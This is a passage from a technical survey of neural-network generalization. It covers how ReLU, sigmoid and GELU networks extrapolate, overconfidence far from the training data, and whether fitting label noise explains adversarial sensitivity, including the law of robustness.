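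The support of the data distribution comes closest to the idea of a training domain, but nobody can observe it directly. It also doesn't distinguish rare inputs from common ones. If the data source adds a little Gaussian noise to every pixel, every possible image is in the support. Distance from the training data can be calculated and is a matter of degree, but it depends on the chosen metric. For example, shifting a finely patterned image sideways by one pixel can move it a large L2 distance without changing what it shows.

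### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks are built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input x and one layer of m units, the network computes

f(x) = c + a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘx + bₘ)

Each term bends at one point, x = −b/w, and is straight on either side of it, so the whole function bends at no more than m points. It is straight between neighbouring bends and beyond the outermost ones. More layers allow more bends, but still a finite number. With many inputs, the bends become boundaries that divide the input space into regions, and within each region every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Any path that keeps going in one direction eventually crosses its last boundary and stays in one region from then on.

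Xu and colleagues show that the predictions of ReLU networks usually become nearly linear soon after the training data end. They prove this for a two-layer network trained with squared error, in the idealized case of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a fixed value, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range had an R² above 0.99.

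In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fit networks to y = x² between −3 and 3. The true slope at x = 3 is 6, so a ReLU network that fits well there continues roughly along the line y = 6x − 9. Its error at a larger x is therefore about (x − 3)².

| x | True value, x² | Straight continuation, 6x − 9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
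| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49 |

More data from the same range improves the fit only within that range. With 12 hidden units, increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error between −3 and 3 from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the improvement came mainly from better placement of the bends. No training point lies beyond 3, so placing a bend there does not reduce the training error.

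Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Sigmoid units have outputs between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid network eventually levels off. The one that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers (the type of network behind most language models), is nearly flat on one side and nearly a sloped line on the other. Fitting x² usually takes some units that are flat on the left and others that are flat on the right, and the trained GELU network kept rising in both directions. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000.

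Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the true function. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh function correctly if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic correctly, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

ReLU networks can extrapolate well when the relation is a straight line, or a flat plane with several inputs. In the same idealized setting, Xu and colleagues prove that the network learns such a relation correctly everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. With d inputs, 2d examples are enough if there is one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the training data left out some directions, for instance when one input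 was always positive. The earlier example with u and v fails this condition, because inputs with u equal to v leave out every direction in which the two differ.

Random starting values can also make a network extrapolate a straight line poorly. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a network with six ReLU units on y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one run, five units started with their bends at x = 1 and the sixth at x = 2. The sixth unit's output was zero for every training input, so training never changed its weight. Beyond x = 2, the unit added its untrained weight times (x − 2) to the prediction. The test error stayed higher than in a run where all six units started with their bends at x = 1.

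### Certainty or a constant?

A classifier usually converts its scores into confidences that add up to 1. With two classes, the confidence in the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first class's score minus the second's. In a ReLU network, s eventually changes linearly with distance as the input moves away in a fixed direction. If s is 0.5t at distance t, the confidence is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. If s has a negative slope, the confidence in the second class approaches 100% in the same way.

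Rocha and colleagues credit Hein and colleagues (2019) with showing that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. This confidence comes from the distance the input has moved and doesn't indicate whether the input resembles the training examples of the predicted class. The result applies less to ordinary images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can move in any direction. The network's confidence at those limits may or may not be high.

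Kang and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Rocha and colleagues summarize, found a tendency that seems to contradict this. Across eight collections of shifted data, the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs tended to approach a constant as the shift increased. The constant was close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that prediction is 10% confidence in each class. For a model trained with squared error, it is the average training label, which would be 3 for x² with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3. The pattern appeared with several loss functions, and in both transformers and convolutional networks, which are common for images.

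Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture. Confidences must lie between 0 and 1, and normalization layers limit the values inside a network, so a very unfamiliar input may produce little output beyond the network's constant terms. The limit on confidences cannot be the whole explanation, because a confidence of 99.995% is also within that range. For the output to approach the constant, a classifier's scores have to stop depending on the input. Normalization can contribute to this because some normalization layers rescale the values for each input to a standard size, so multiplying all of those values by ten no longer multiplies the scores by ten.

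| Model | Likely behaviour far from the data |
|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU network with unlimited numerical output and no normalization | A straight line, with growing error if the true relation curves |
| The same kind of network with sigmoid units | A plateau, which may be at the wrong level |
| ReLU classifier without normalization, input moving far in one direction | Nearly complete confidence in one class |
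| Larger network with normalization and high-dimensional inputs | Often a drift toward the best constant prediction |

The last row describes only a tendency, since an unusual input can still produce a confident error, as the lion in the city street did. When predictions do drift toward a constant, that constant is a sensible answer for a classifier given an unfamiliar input, but it can be badly wrong for a model that predicts a quantity. Rocha and colleagues point out that a plausible average raises less suspicion than an absurdly large number.

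### Guarantees for smooth functions

The bound from Ben-David and colleagues adds the distance between two domains to the in-domain error, so it stays above zero however small that error is. Similar bounds for numerical predictions have the same weakness. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) instead uses a bound that multiplies the in-domain error.

Any two models that the training method could choose have a largest difference in the new domain and a typical difference in the training domain. The multiplier, Δ, is the highest ratio of the first to the second across all such pairs. The bound is the in-domain error times Δ, plus a term that is small if at least one of these models fits both domains well. If Δ is finite and the second term can be made small, reducing the in-domain error also reduces the out-of-domain error, even when the domains are far apart. For the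 rules "return u" and "return v", Δ is infinite because they never differ in the training domain but do differ outside it.

For polynomials in one variable, Δ can be very large. If the training inputs run from −1 to 1 and the new ones from −ω to ω, Δ is at most n × ζⁿ, where n is the degree and ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1). With ω = 1.25, ζ is 2, so Δ is at most 10,240 for degree 10. The cubic failed because of the same kind of growth. Raising the degree only slowly as the amount of data increases keeps Δ under control, but the error then shrinks much more slowly.

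Extrapolation slows the convergence of polynomial approximations less when there are many variables. Convergence is already fairly slow in that case, and Adcock and colleagues prove that extrapolation can sometimes preserve the same rate, which they call a blessing of high dimensionality. Their theorem covers holomorphic functions such as sin x and eˣ, which are smooth enough to extend to complex numbers. The training inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in every variable, and the test inputs can come from anywhere in a larger box.

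How far the box can extend depends on how smooth the function is. Each variable i has a number bᵢ, which is larger if the function is less smooth in that variable, and ε is an overall allowance. If the box runs from −ω to ω in every variable, the main requirement is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) × (b₁ + b₂ + …) < ε

For m training examples, the error shrinks in proportion to (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p), provided the bᵢ also decrease quickly enough. Here p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives faster convergence.

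If ω = 1.25 and p = 1/2, then ζ³ − 1 = 7, so the bᵢ must add up to less than ε/7. By the definition of bᵢ, the function must then remain smooth out to at least 8 in each variable when the others stay within their original range. A guarantee that extends only a quarter beyond the training range therefore requires smoothness out to eight times that range. The logarithm also weakens the error bound. With a million examples, m/log⁴ m is only about 27 (using natural logarithms), so the bound is a constant divided by 27.

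The guarantee is also weak for noisy data. Its error bound includes a term proportional to the L2 norm of all the measurement errors, divided by log² m. If every measurement is off by 0.1, that term is about 0.12 for 10,000 examples and 0.52 for a million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. It grows because the theorem covers the worst possible pattern of errors.

The theorem covers polynomials and specially designed tanh networks that imitate them. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do no better than the polynomials and differ from those people normally use. Their smoothness assumption suits many problems in physics and engineering, where a solution often varies smoothly with an equation's parameters, but not classifying photographs, where the label changes abruptly at the boundary between two classes.

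### Predicting combinations from single changes

A laboratory may have tested many drugs one at a time and want to predict the effect of two together. Each input stays within the range already tested, and only the combination is new. Without further assumptions, the data do not determine the combined effect. For example, the function y = x₁x₂ is zero whenever either input is zero, so experiments with one drug at a time cannot distinguish it from y = 0.

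*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) shows that random variation can supply the missing information if it enters the system in the right place. Suppose the outcome is e^(x₁ + x₂ + noise), where the noise is normally distributed with mean zero. The median outcome is 1 when both inputs are zero and 2.72 when one input is 1 and the other is zero. A model that adds the two effects predicts 2.72 + 2.72 − 1 = 4.44 when both inputs are 1, but the true median is e² = 7.39.

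Because the noise is inside the exponential, experiments with one active input produce outcomes from a wide range of the curve. A model that learns the full distribution of those outcomes can work out the curve's shape, and from that what happens when both inputs are 1. If the noise were added after the exponential, measurements on single inputs would not contain this information.

Šola and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can recover the effect of every combination within the ranges of the single inputs. The proof requires each interaction to be a smooth, nonlinear function of a weighted sum of inputs plus noise, and the outcome must either always rise or always fall as the noise increases. Polynomial interactions such as x₁x₂ are excluded, the noise must be able to take arbitrarily large values, and no two interactions can have the same set of inputs. Their neural network version,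 DExtrI, does not enforce all of these conditions.

The model was trained on the effects of single cancer drugs and tested on drug combinations. The table gives the mean squared error, with responses divided by the standard deviation of the training data.

| Method | Screen with 38 drugs | Screen with 101 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.045 | 0.820 |
| Engression, which also learns distributions | 1.477 | 0.863 |
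| Additive networks, without interactions | 1.675 | 0.731 |
| Linear regression | 1.759 | 0.869 |
| Standard network | 2.519 | 0.807 |

DExtrI was clearly best on the smaller screen, but a method that ignores interactions did better on the larger one. An error of 1 means that predictions typically miss by as much as the training responses vary, so even the best results are rough. In another experiment, Šola and colleagues predicted how well small networks would perform when five training settings changed at once. The training data for each task were 39 runs in which only one setting changed, and every test case lay outside the convex hull of those runs. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks.

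### Does a model need the exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues argue for a much stricter condition, under which a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. An approximation fitted to examples does not meet this condition, however accurate it is in the training domain.

To extrapolate correctly at any distance, a model must be able to represent the true relation exactly, and the training data must determine which of its possible functions is the right one. A ReLU network can represent the absolute value |x| exactly, since |x| consists of two straight lines. If the training range includes the bend at zero, the network can continue both lines correctly at any distance. A ReLU network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data covering only three of them would not determine where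 the others are.

The condition is reasonable if the answers must be exact at any distance, but too strong if they only need to be useful. No polynomial equals eˣ, but the theorem from Adcock and colleagues covers eˣ, so with exact data a suitable polynomial can approximate it as closely as desired outside the training range, within a limited box. A ReLU network that has learned |x| is right everywhere, although the theorem does not cover |x| because the function has a sharp corner. A model can therefore extrapolate successfully either because it has the right form or because the true function is smooth enough to approximate a little way beyond the data. The condition is also hard to check for photographs, since nobody can write down the exact rule that connects pixels to the word "cat".

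Distance from the training data predicted errors well for the fitted networks in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, but it can be misleading for a model that has the right rule. Rocha and colleagues tested models on a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that had recovered the exact rule could identify 56.3% of the distant test points as ones whose answers the training data determined. Groups of neural networks gave confident wrong answers at those points, and methods based on distance rated them the most uncertain.

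Guo and colleagues give a less optimistic account of fitted networks, based on a formula by Domingos. The formula describes a trained network's output as its output before training plus a correction from each training example. The size of each correction depends on how similarly the network's outputs for the new input and the training example respond to changes in its parameters. If a new input has no such similarity to any training example at any stage of training, the network's output for it doesn't change.

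To illustrate this, they trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and plotted these parameter responses in two dimensions. After training, digits 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, but digits 5 to 9 did not. The plot is suggestive but not conclusive. Balestriero and colleagues tested eight other methods of plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions and found that all of them lost the information about which points were outside the hull. A plot also cannot show whether a new classifier trained on the same responses could separate the unseen digits. Since the network had no labels for 5 to 9, no assumption about smoothness or functional form would have let it label a 7 correctly.

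In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues changed only the style of the digits. They trained a network on handwritten images of all ten digits and tested it on ten printed images of each. They describe its extrapolation as poor, but accuracy was low for 6, 7 and 9 and relatively high for the other seven digits. Accuracy tended to be higher for digits whose printed and handwritten forms produced more similar parameter responses.

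## Does fitting noise make a model more sensitive to small input changes?

When a training point has a wrong label and its neighbours all have the right one, a model that fits the wrong label must change its answer over a short distance and then change it back. Over-fitting in the narrow sense can therefore cause sensitivity. But networks trained on clean labels are sensitive too, so it is harder to say how much of the sensitivity of real networks comes from fitting noise.

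### A wrong label among correct ones

Suppose inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the correct label for all of them is "cat". The training set has 1,000 inputs about 0.01 apart, and ten of them, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, are mislabeled "dog". A classifier that matches every training label must output "dog" at 0.5 but "cat" at 0.49 and 0.51, so the region around 0.5 where it is wrong is less than 0.02 wide.

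If each pocket is 0.002 wide, the ten have a total width of 0.02, and the in-domain error is 0.2%. But a perturbation of up to 0.1 can move an input into a pocket from either side, so perturbations of this size can cause errors on about 20% of inputs. Perturbations of up to 0.5 can cause errors on every input. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs that some perturbation of a given size can turn into errors.

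The in-domain error depends on the total width of the pockets, while the adversarial risk depends mostly on how many there are and where they lie. With ten times as much data and the same share of wrong labels, there would be 100 pockets. If each were a tenth as wide, the in-domain error would still be 0.2%. But if the pockets were evenly spaced, a perturbation of 0.05 could now reach a pocket from any point in the domain.

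The same is true of regression. In the earlier example, adding a narrow spike to the line at each observation barely changes its in-domain error. If the spikes are triangles, the tallest ones rise 0.12 over a distance of 0.001, a slope of about 120, compared with 0.96 for the line alone.

Pockets can easily fill a range from 0 to 10, but in a space with 784 dimensions, even thousands of them could be far from almost every input. The example therefore doesn't show what happens with images.

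### Sensitivity and the generalization gap

The Jacobian of a model at an input is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input number. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. For the earlier model 2p − q + 2r, the rates are 2, −1 and 2, so the norm is 3. A worst-case perturbation of L2 size 0.03 therefore changed the output by 0.09. If we add small random noise of variance v to every input number, the expected squared change in the output is about v times the squared norm. With many outputs, the norm mainly measures average sensitivity.

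Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured this norm in thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. One group of 2,160 networks all classified the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but differed in width, depth, type of unit, starting values and training method. Those with a larger average norm on test images tended to have a larger generalization gap, which is the drop from training accuracy to test accuracy. The same pattern appeared in the other image collections they tested.

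In one comparison, they trained pairs of networks on the same images with identical settings, one network on the true labels and the other on random labels, and kept the pairs in which both reached a perfect training score. The networks that had fitted random labels consistently had larger norms, so the labels must account for the difference. But the norm also rose with changes that added no noise, such as computing each training step from the whole training set instead of a small batch.

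Fitting clean labels exactly does not make a network highly sensitive to small changes in its input near the training data. Novak and colleagues measured this sensitivity by the norm of the network's input-output Jacobian. They followed an elliptical path through three MNIST training images and found that the norm fell sharply near each of them.

The norm can be a misleading guide to whether an individual image is misclassified. Test images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The cause is the step that converts scores into confidences. With two classes, the confidence p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the score difference. That factor is 0.25 at a confidence of 50% and 0.00005 at 99.995%, so a confident error can have a norm 5,000 times smaller than that of an undecided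 answer.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran therefore measured sensitivity before this step in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020). They added random noise to test images and calculated the variance of the resulting change in the average score. The logarithm of this variance had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test loss across convolutional networks of various designs and sizes, trained on part of CIFAR-10. The correlations were much weaker in a second comparison, of four standard designs with test accuracies of up to 87%.

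| Measure of sensitivity | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Variance of the change in scores | 0.648 |
| Jacobian norm of the scores | 0.414 |
| Variance of the change in confidences | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm of the confidences | 0.116 |

The figure of 0.97 may partly reflect the scale of the scores. Forouzesh and colleagues point out that dividing all of a network's scores by α leaves its accuracy unchanged but divides the loss by roughly α and the variance by α². Differences in scale alone would therefore make the loss proportional to the square root of the variance, as their theory predicts. They also note that the measure does not use labels, so it cannot fully capture the loss when some labels are random, and that a correlation does not establish a cause.

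### Label noise and adversarial risk

A more direct test is to train a model on some wrong labels and then search for adversarial examples. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) did this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* Their training set had 4,000 examples, each made by adding random noise to every pixel of one of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They flipped some of the labels, trained a network to match them all, and looked for worst-case perturbations with an L-infinity size of up to 64/255, about a quarter of the range from black to white. With strong pixel noise, the adversarial risk rose considerably over a range of flip rates while the test error stayed close to zero.

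With weak pixel noise, the examples of a digit were nearly identical, so the network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones and failed to fit their labels. Its test error and adversarial risk both stayed low. The wrong labels were in the training data in both cases, but they increased test error and adversarial risk only when the network fitted them. A network also had far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when it had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, than after it had fitted both.

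Sanyal and colleagues also proved that fitting wrong labels must create adversarial risk if much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each containing only one true class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that condition. In their theorem, the training inputs are m independent draws from some distribution, each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and a two-class classifier matches every label. Take any closed, bounded region that contains a share μ of the distribution, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If

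m ≥ (8N / μη) × ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk for perturbations of size ρ is at least μ/4.

The proof uses the fact that any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. With enough data, each ball that holds a good share of the distribution will almost certainly contain a mislabelled example from its more common class. A classifier that fits the wrong label misclassifies that example, so every other input of that class in the ball is within ρ of an error. The argument does not depend on the kind of classifier or how it was trained.

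Ten balls are enough to cover inputs between 0 and 10 with perturbations of up to 1. If 1% of labels are wrong and δ is 5%, about 48,000 examples then guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 25%. The guarantee is impractical for images, because covering every possible 28 by 28 grey image at ρ = 0.2 in the L-infinity norm takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal estimate more roughly that the theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, but they note that experiments show the effect with 50,000.

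A better proof cannot close the gap without further assumptions. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, they show that some classifier can match 1.01ᵈ noisy labels with an adversarial risk that shrinks to zero as d grows. With d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10 images, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. The classifier can confine its errors to tiny pockets around the mislabelled points, and the training points are so far apart that a small change to nearly any other input won't reach a pocket. If real networks become sensitive after fitting a few thousand wrong labels, the explanation must involve the structure of real images or the shape of the pockets that networks create.

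Paleka and Sanyal use inputs that lie on a line in a plane to illustrate how the shape of the regions a classifier gets wrong could matter. Around each mislabelled point, the classifier has a T-shaped region of wrong answers, with its stem touching the line and its wide bar just above the line. The stem covers very little of the line, so the in-domain error is small. But a slight upward push moves any input beneath the bar into that region. They present this as something networks may do, not as an established account.

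### Low average error with a large worst-case error

In linear regression, we can calculate how fitting noise affects sensitivity. The largest change that an input perturbation of L2 norm α can cause in a linear model's output is α times the L2 norm of the model's parameters.

Benign over-fitting spreads the noise over many minor directions, in which the inputs vary little. Let T be the total variance in those directions, which is also the average squared length of an input's minor part (its component in those directions). If a training label is off by e, the model can fit the error by adding a multiple of that input's minor part to its parameter vector. The smallest addition that works has a squared length of about e²/T. The minor parts of different inputs are almost at right angles, so the squared lengths add up, and the additions for n labels with noise variance σ² have a total squared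 length of about nσ²/T.

A data set of 1,000 examples might have 10 important input directions with a variance of 1 each, and 100,000 minor directions with a total variance of 0.1. Fitting noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would then add about 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.0002 to the mean squared error, equivalent to a typical error of 0.014. It would also add parameters with an L2 norm of √(1,000 × 0.01 / 0.1) = 10. The inputs have a typical length of about 3.2, and a worst-case perturbation of size 0.1 could change the output by 1, roughly 70 times the typical error.

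Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove the general result that, as n grows under the conditions for benign over-fitting, the excess in-domain error of the exact fit with the smallest parameters goes to zero, while its worst-case error for any fixed perturbation size goes to infinity. The result requires the noise variance to be large compared with T/n. The true rule is not very sensitive, because its parameters are of limited size. Without noise, the exact fit is never more sensitive than the true rule, because its parameters are a projection of the true ones. Fitted noise therefore causes all of the growth in sensitivity in this setting.

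A penalty on large parameters does not necessarily help. Hao and Zhang show that no such penalty can keep both errors low if the input variances and the true parameters decline slowly from one direction to the next and the noise is not too strong. If either declines quickly, a model that uses only the first few directions can keep both errors low, much as principal component regression did under distribution shift.

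The result extends to two-layer ReLU networks if their output is approximated as linear in the changes to their parameters. The hidden layer must have far more units than the square of the input dimension, which for a 224 by 224 colour image means far more than 20 billion.

### The law of robustness

Could a larger model fit the noise smoothly? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that it would have to be much larger than an exact fit alone requires. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere, with input changes measured by L2 size. For n examples, d input numbers and p parameters, their law states that, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

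L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise variance and ε is how far the training error falls below it. Matching n labels takes roughly n parameters, but matching them while keeping L at a fixed level takes roughly nd parameters. For 1.28 million images of 150,528 numbers each, nd is about 1.9 × 10¹¹.

The law has three assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters must change the model's output only slightly, and no parameter can be extremely large.
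- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is close to its average value on almost all inputs, with typical deviations of about L/√d. Gaussian inputs and points spread uniformly over a sphere satisfy it when scaled to a length of about 1, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels must contain noise, because otherwise the model might include a smooth function that is exactly right.

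The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. To match the labels, the function must be far from its average on the inputs labelled +1, those labelled −1, or both. By isoperimetry, the probability that it is this far from its average is about e^(−d/L²) for a single input, ignoring constants, and about e^(−nd/L²) for n inputs. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law, that L is at least about √(nd/p).

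The law is compatible with Hao and Zhang's result, in which sensitivity grows even when the number of parameters far exceeds the number of examples. A linear model has one parameter per input number, so p = d and the bound reduces to (ε/σ)√n. The parameters that absorb the noise also grow in proportion to √n if T stays fixed. Adding input directions raises p and d by the same factor, so their ratio in the law stays the same.

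Even a model with nd parameters might not be smooth. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two kinds of model. Models with fixed random features stayed sensitive at every size, while some networks whose output is linear in parameter changes reached the level of smoothness the law allows once they had about nd parameters.

A smooth exact fit can also be useless for prediction. Bubeck and Sellke construct one with n(d + 1) parameters by storing every training example and placing a gently sloping bump at each, with a height equal to the example's label. The function outputs zero for any input at least a distance of 1 from all the stored ones, as new inputs usually are on a high-dimensional sphere.

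The biggest uncertainty in applying the law is what value of d to use. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of d. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet.

| Dimension used for 1.28 million images | n × dimension |
|---|---|
| 150,528 (all pixel values) | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
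| 1,505 (one hundredth of that) | 1.9 × 10⁹ |
| 40 (the cited estimate) | 5.1 × 10⁷ |

Bubeck and Sellke's own calculation assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the pixel count, and estimates that a robust ImageNet model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks trained to resist perturbations on ImageNet at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that these networks may have been too small to be robust, but call the argument highly speculative. If the effective dimension were 40, the networks would already have been large enough.

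MNIST allows a rough check of the law, which predicts a need for about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters given 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150. In an earlier experiment, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. That is closer to the law's prediction than to the 60,000 parameters needed for an exact fit, though the experiment measured perturbations by L-infinity size and tested new images.

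The guarantee is much weaker without isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove that any bounded data gives a bound proportional to √(n/p), which no longer depends on d. Their second bound, proportional to n^(1/d), holds for any number of parameters, but n^(1/d) is only 1.0001 for the ImageNet figures.

Peter gives an explicit version that divides the bound by 512. For a network with 10⁸ parameters and the full pixel count, √(nd/p) is about 44, so the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is less than 0.09, which any useful classifier would exceed anyway. The law describes how smoothness scales with size but does not give a usable number for a particular network. It also applies only to the function's steepest point, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that an exact fit can be almost flat on average. A large Lipschitz constant therefore does not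 mean that typical inputs have adversarial examples nearby.

### Sensitivity without wrong labels

Fitting wrong labels does not appear to be the main cause of a model's sensitivity to small input changes. Sanyal and colleagues found some wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they conclude that removing them would not be enough to eliminate most adversarial examples, because networks are more vulnerable than fitting those labels can explain.

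They suggest that ordinary training also favours boundaries that are too simple. In a version of their example, the inputs are points on a staircase, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on, and the two classes alternate. A straight line through the middle and a zigzag that gives each input the class of the nearest point both fit this clean data exactly. The line passes about 0.35 from every point and the zigzag stays 0.5 away, so a smaller change to an input can cross the line.

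More detailed labels can give a network a better decision boundary. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its predictions into broader classes. At every perturbation size they tested, this network had a lower adversarial risk than one trained directly on the broad classes.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image collections contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right label on new images but that a tiny perturbation can alter. A network that uses them will be both accurate and sensitive, even if it has fitted no noise.

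In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues labeled each adversarial image with the wrong class its perturbation targeted. For example, a picture of a dog altered so that a network classified it as a cat was labeled "cat" in the new training set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that, in one version, only non-robust features could predict these labels. Networks trained on such sets still learned to classify ordinary images. If the perturbations merely reflected one network's fitted errors, training on them should not help another network recognize real cats. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set limited to robust features, and ordinary training on it produced networks with some resistance to attack.

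Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which also suggests that the networks rely on shared features. This is weaker evidence than the relabelling experiment, because two networks that fitted the same wrong labels would have pockets of error in the same places, which could also explain the result. The evidence would be stronger if the networks had learned from separate data.

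Later papers dispute what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, since good features should also help models learn general-purpose representations of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* accepts that some adversarial examples use predictive features but separates them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Fitted noise could produce such bugs, so some adversarial examples may come from predictive features and others from fitted noise.

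### Over-fitting in robust training

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network less sensitive to small input changes. At each step, the algorithm searches for small changes to the current training images that raise the loss, then trains on the altered images. If it works, the network assigns the same label throughout a small neighbourhood of each image, which leaves less room for small regions around mislabelled images where the network predicts the wrong label.

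Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network matched every training label. An adversarially trained one missed 997, 994 of which were randomized. About 9,000 of the 60,000 training images had random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong. Adversarial training therefore avoided fitting some of the noise, but the network still matched about 7,000 wrong labels.

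Resisting noise also makes it harder for a model to learn unusual but correctly labelled images, because they look much like mislabelled ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 against L2 perturbations of different sizes and measured its accuracy on unaltered images.

| Perturbation size in training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.25% | 99.98% |
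| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

The networks tended to miss training images that were unlike others in their class, along with test images that resembled them.

Robust training can also over-fit, lowering the worst-case error on the training images but not on new ones. One possible remedy is to stop training when the training error reaches the noise level, since the law of robustness requires an enormous model only below that level. Bubeck and Sellke report that experiments by Rice and colleagues (2020) confirmed that early stopping helps. It may help because networks learn wrong labels late in training, as Sanyal and colleagues found.

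Researchers disagree about whether larger networks are more robust. Bubeck and Sellke cite several experiments in which increasing a network's size made it much more robust, while Hao and Zhang cite others in which it made the network less robust. The law of robustness is compatible with both results, because it gives the minimum size a network needs to fit the data smoothly but doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth fit.

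### How much of the sensitivity comes from over-fitting?

The best indication comes from Paleka and Sanyal's tests with labelling errors that people actually made. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people had labelled each picture and the majority was wrong about 9% of the time. A network that matched all of these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, but the same rate of uniformly random errors made a network less robust. Human errors also reduced robustness less than random ones on CIFAR-100, where the rate was about 40%. A likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby.

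Fitting noise is therefore a real cause of sensitivity, and in linear regression it can be the main cause. For ordinary image datasets, it probably explains only a small part of the sensitivity, because networks trained on the original labels are already vulnerable to small input changes and realistic labeling errors add little. None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributes to the total.

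In the broad sense, over-fitting also includes relying on non-robust features. These predict labels well on images from the training source but fail on deliberately altered images, which that source almost never produces. Calling this over-fitting does not explain why such small changes are enough to alter the features, and collecting more images from the same source would not make a network less likely to use them.

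## Why do many inputs make the response to a small change hard to predict?

Image networks change their answers after some very slight changes to an image, even when they have fitted few or no wrong labels. One possible reason is the number of inputs, which might make the response to a small change large or hard to predict. A linear model with many inputs can respond strongly, but anyone who knows its weights can calculate the response exactly. Conversely, dividing a complicated network's output by a thousand makes every response small but no easier to predict.

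### A sum of many small changes

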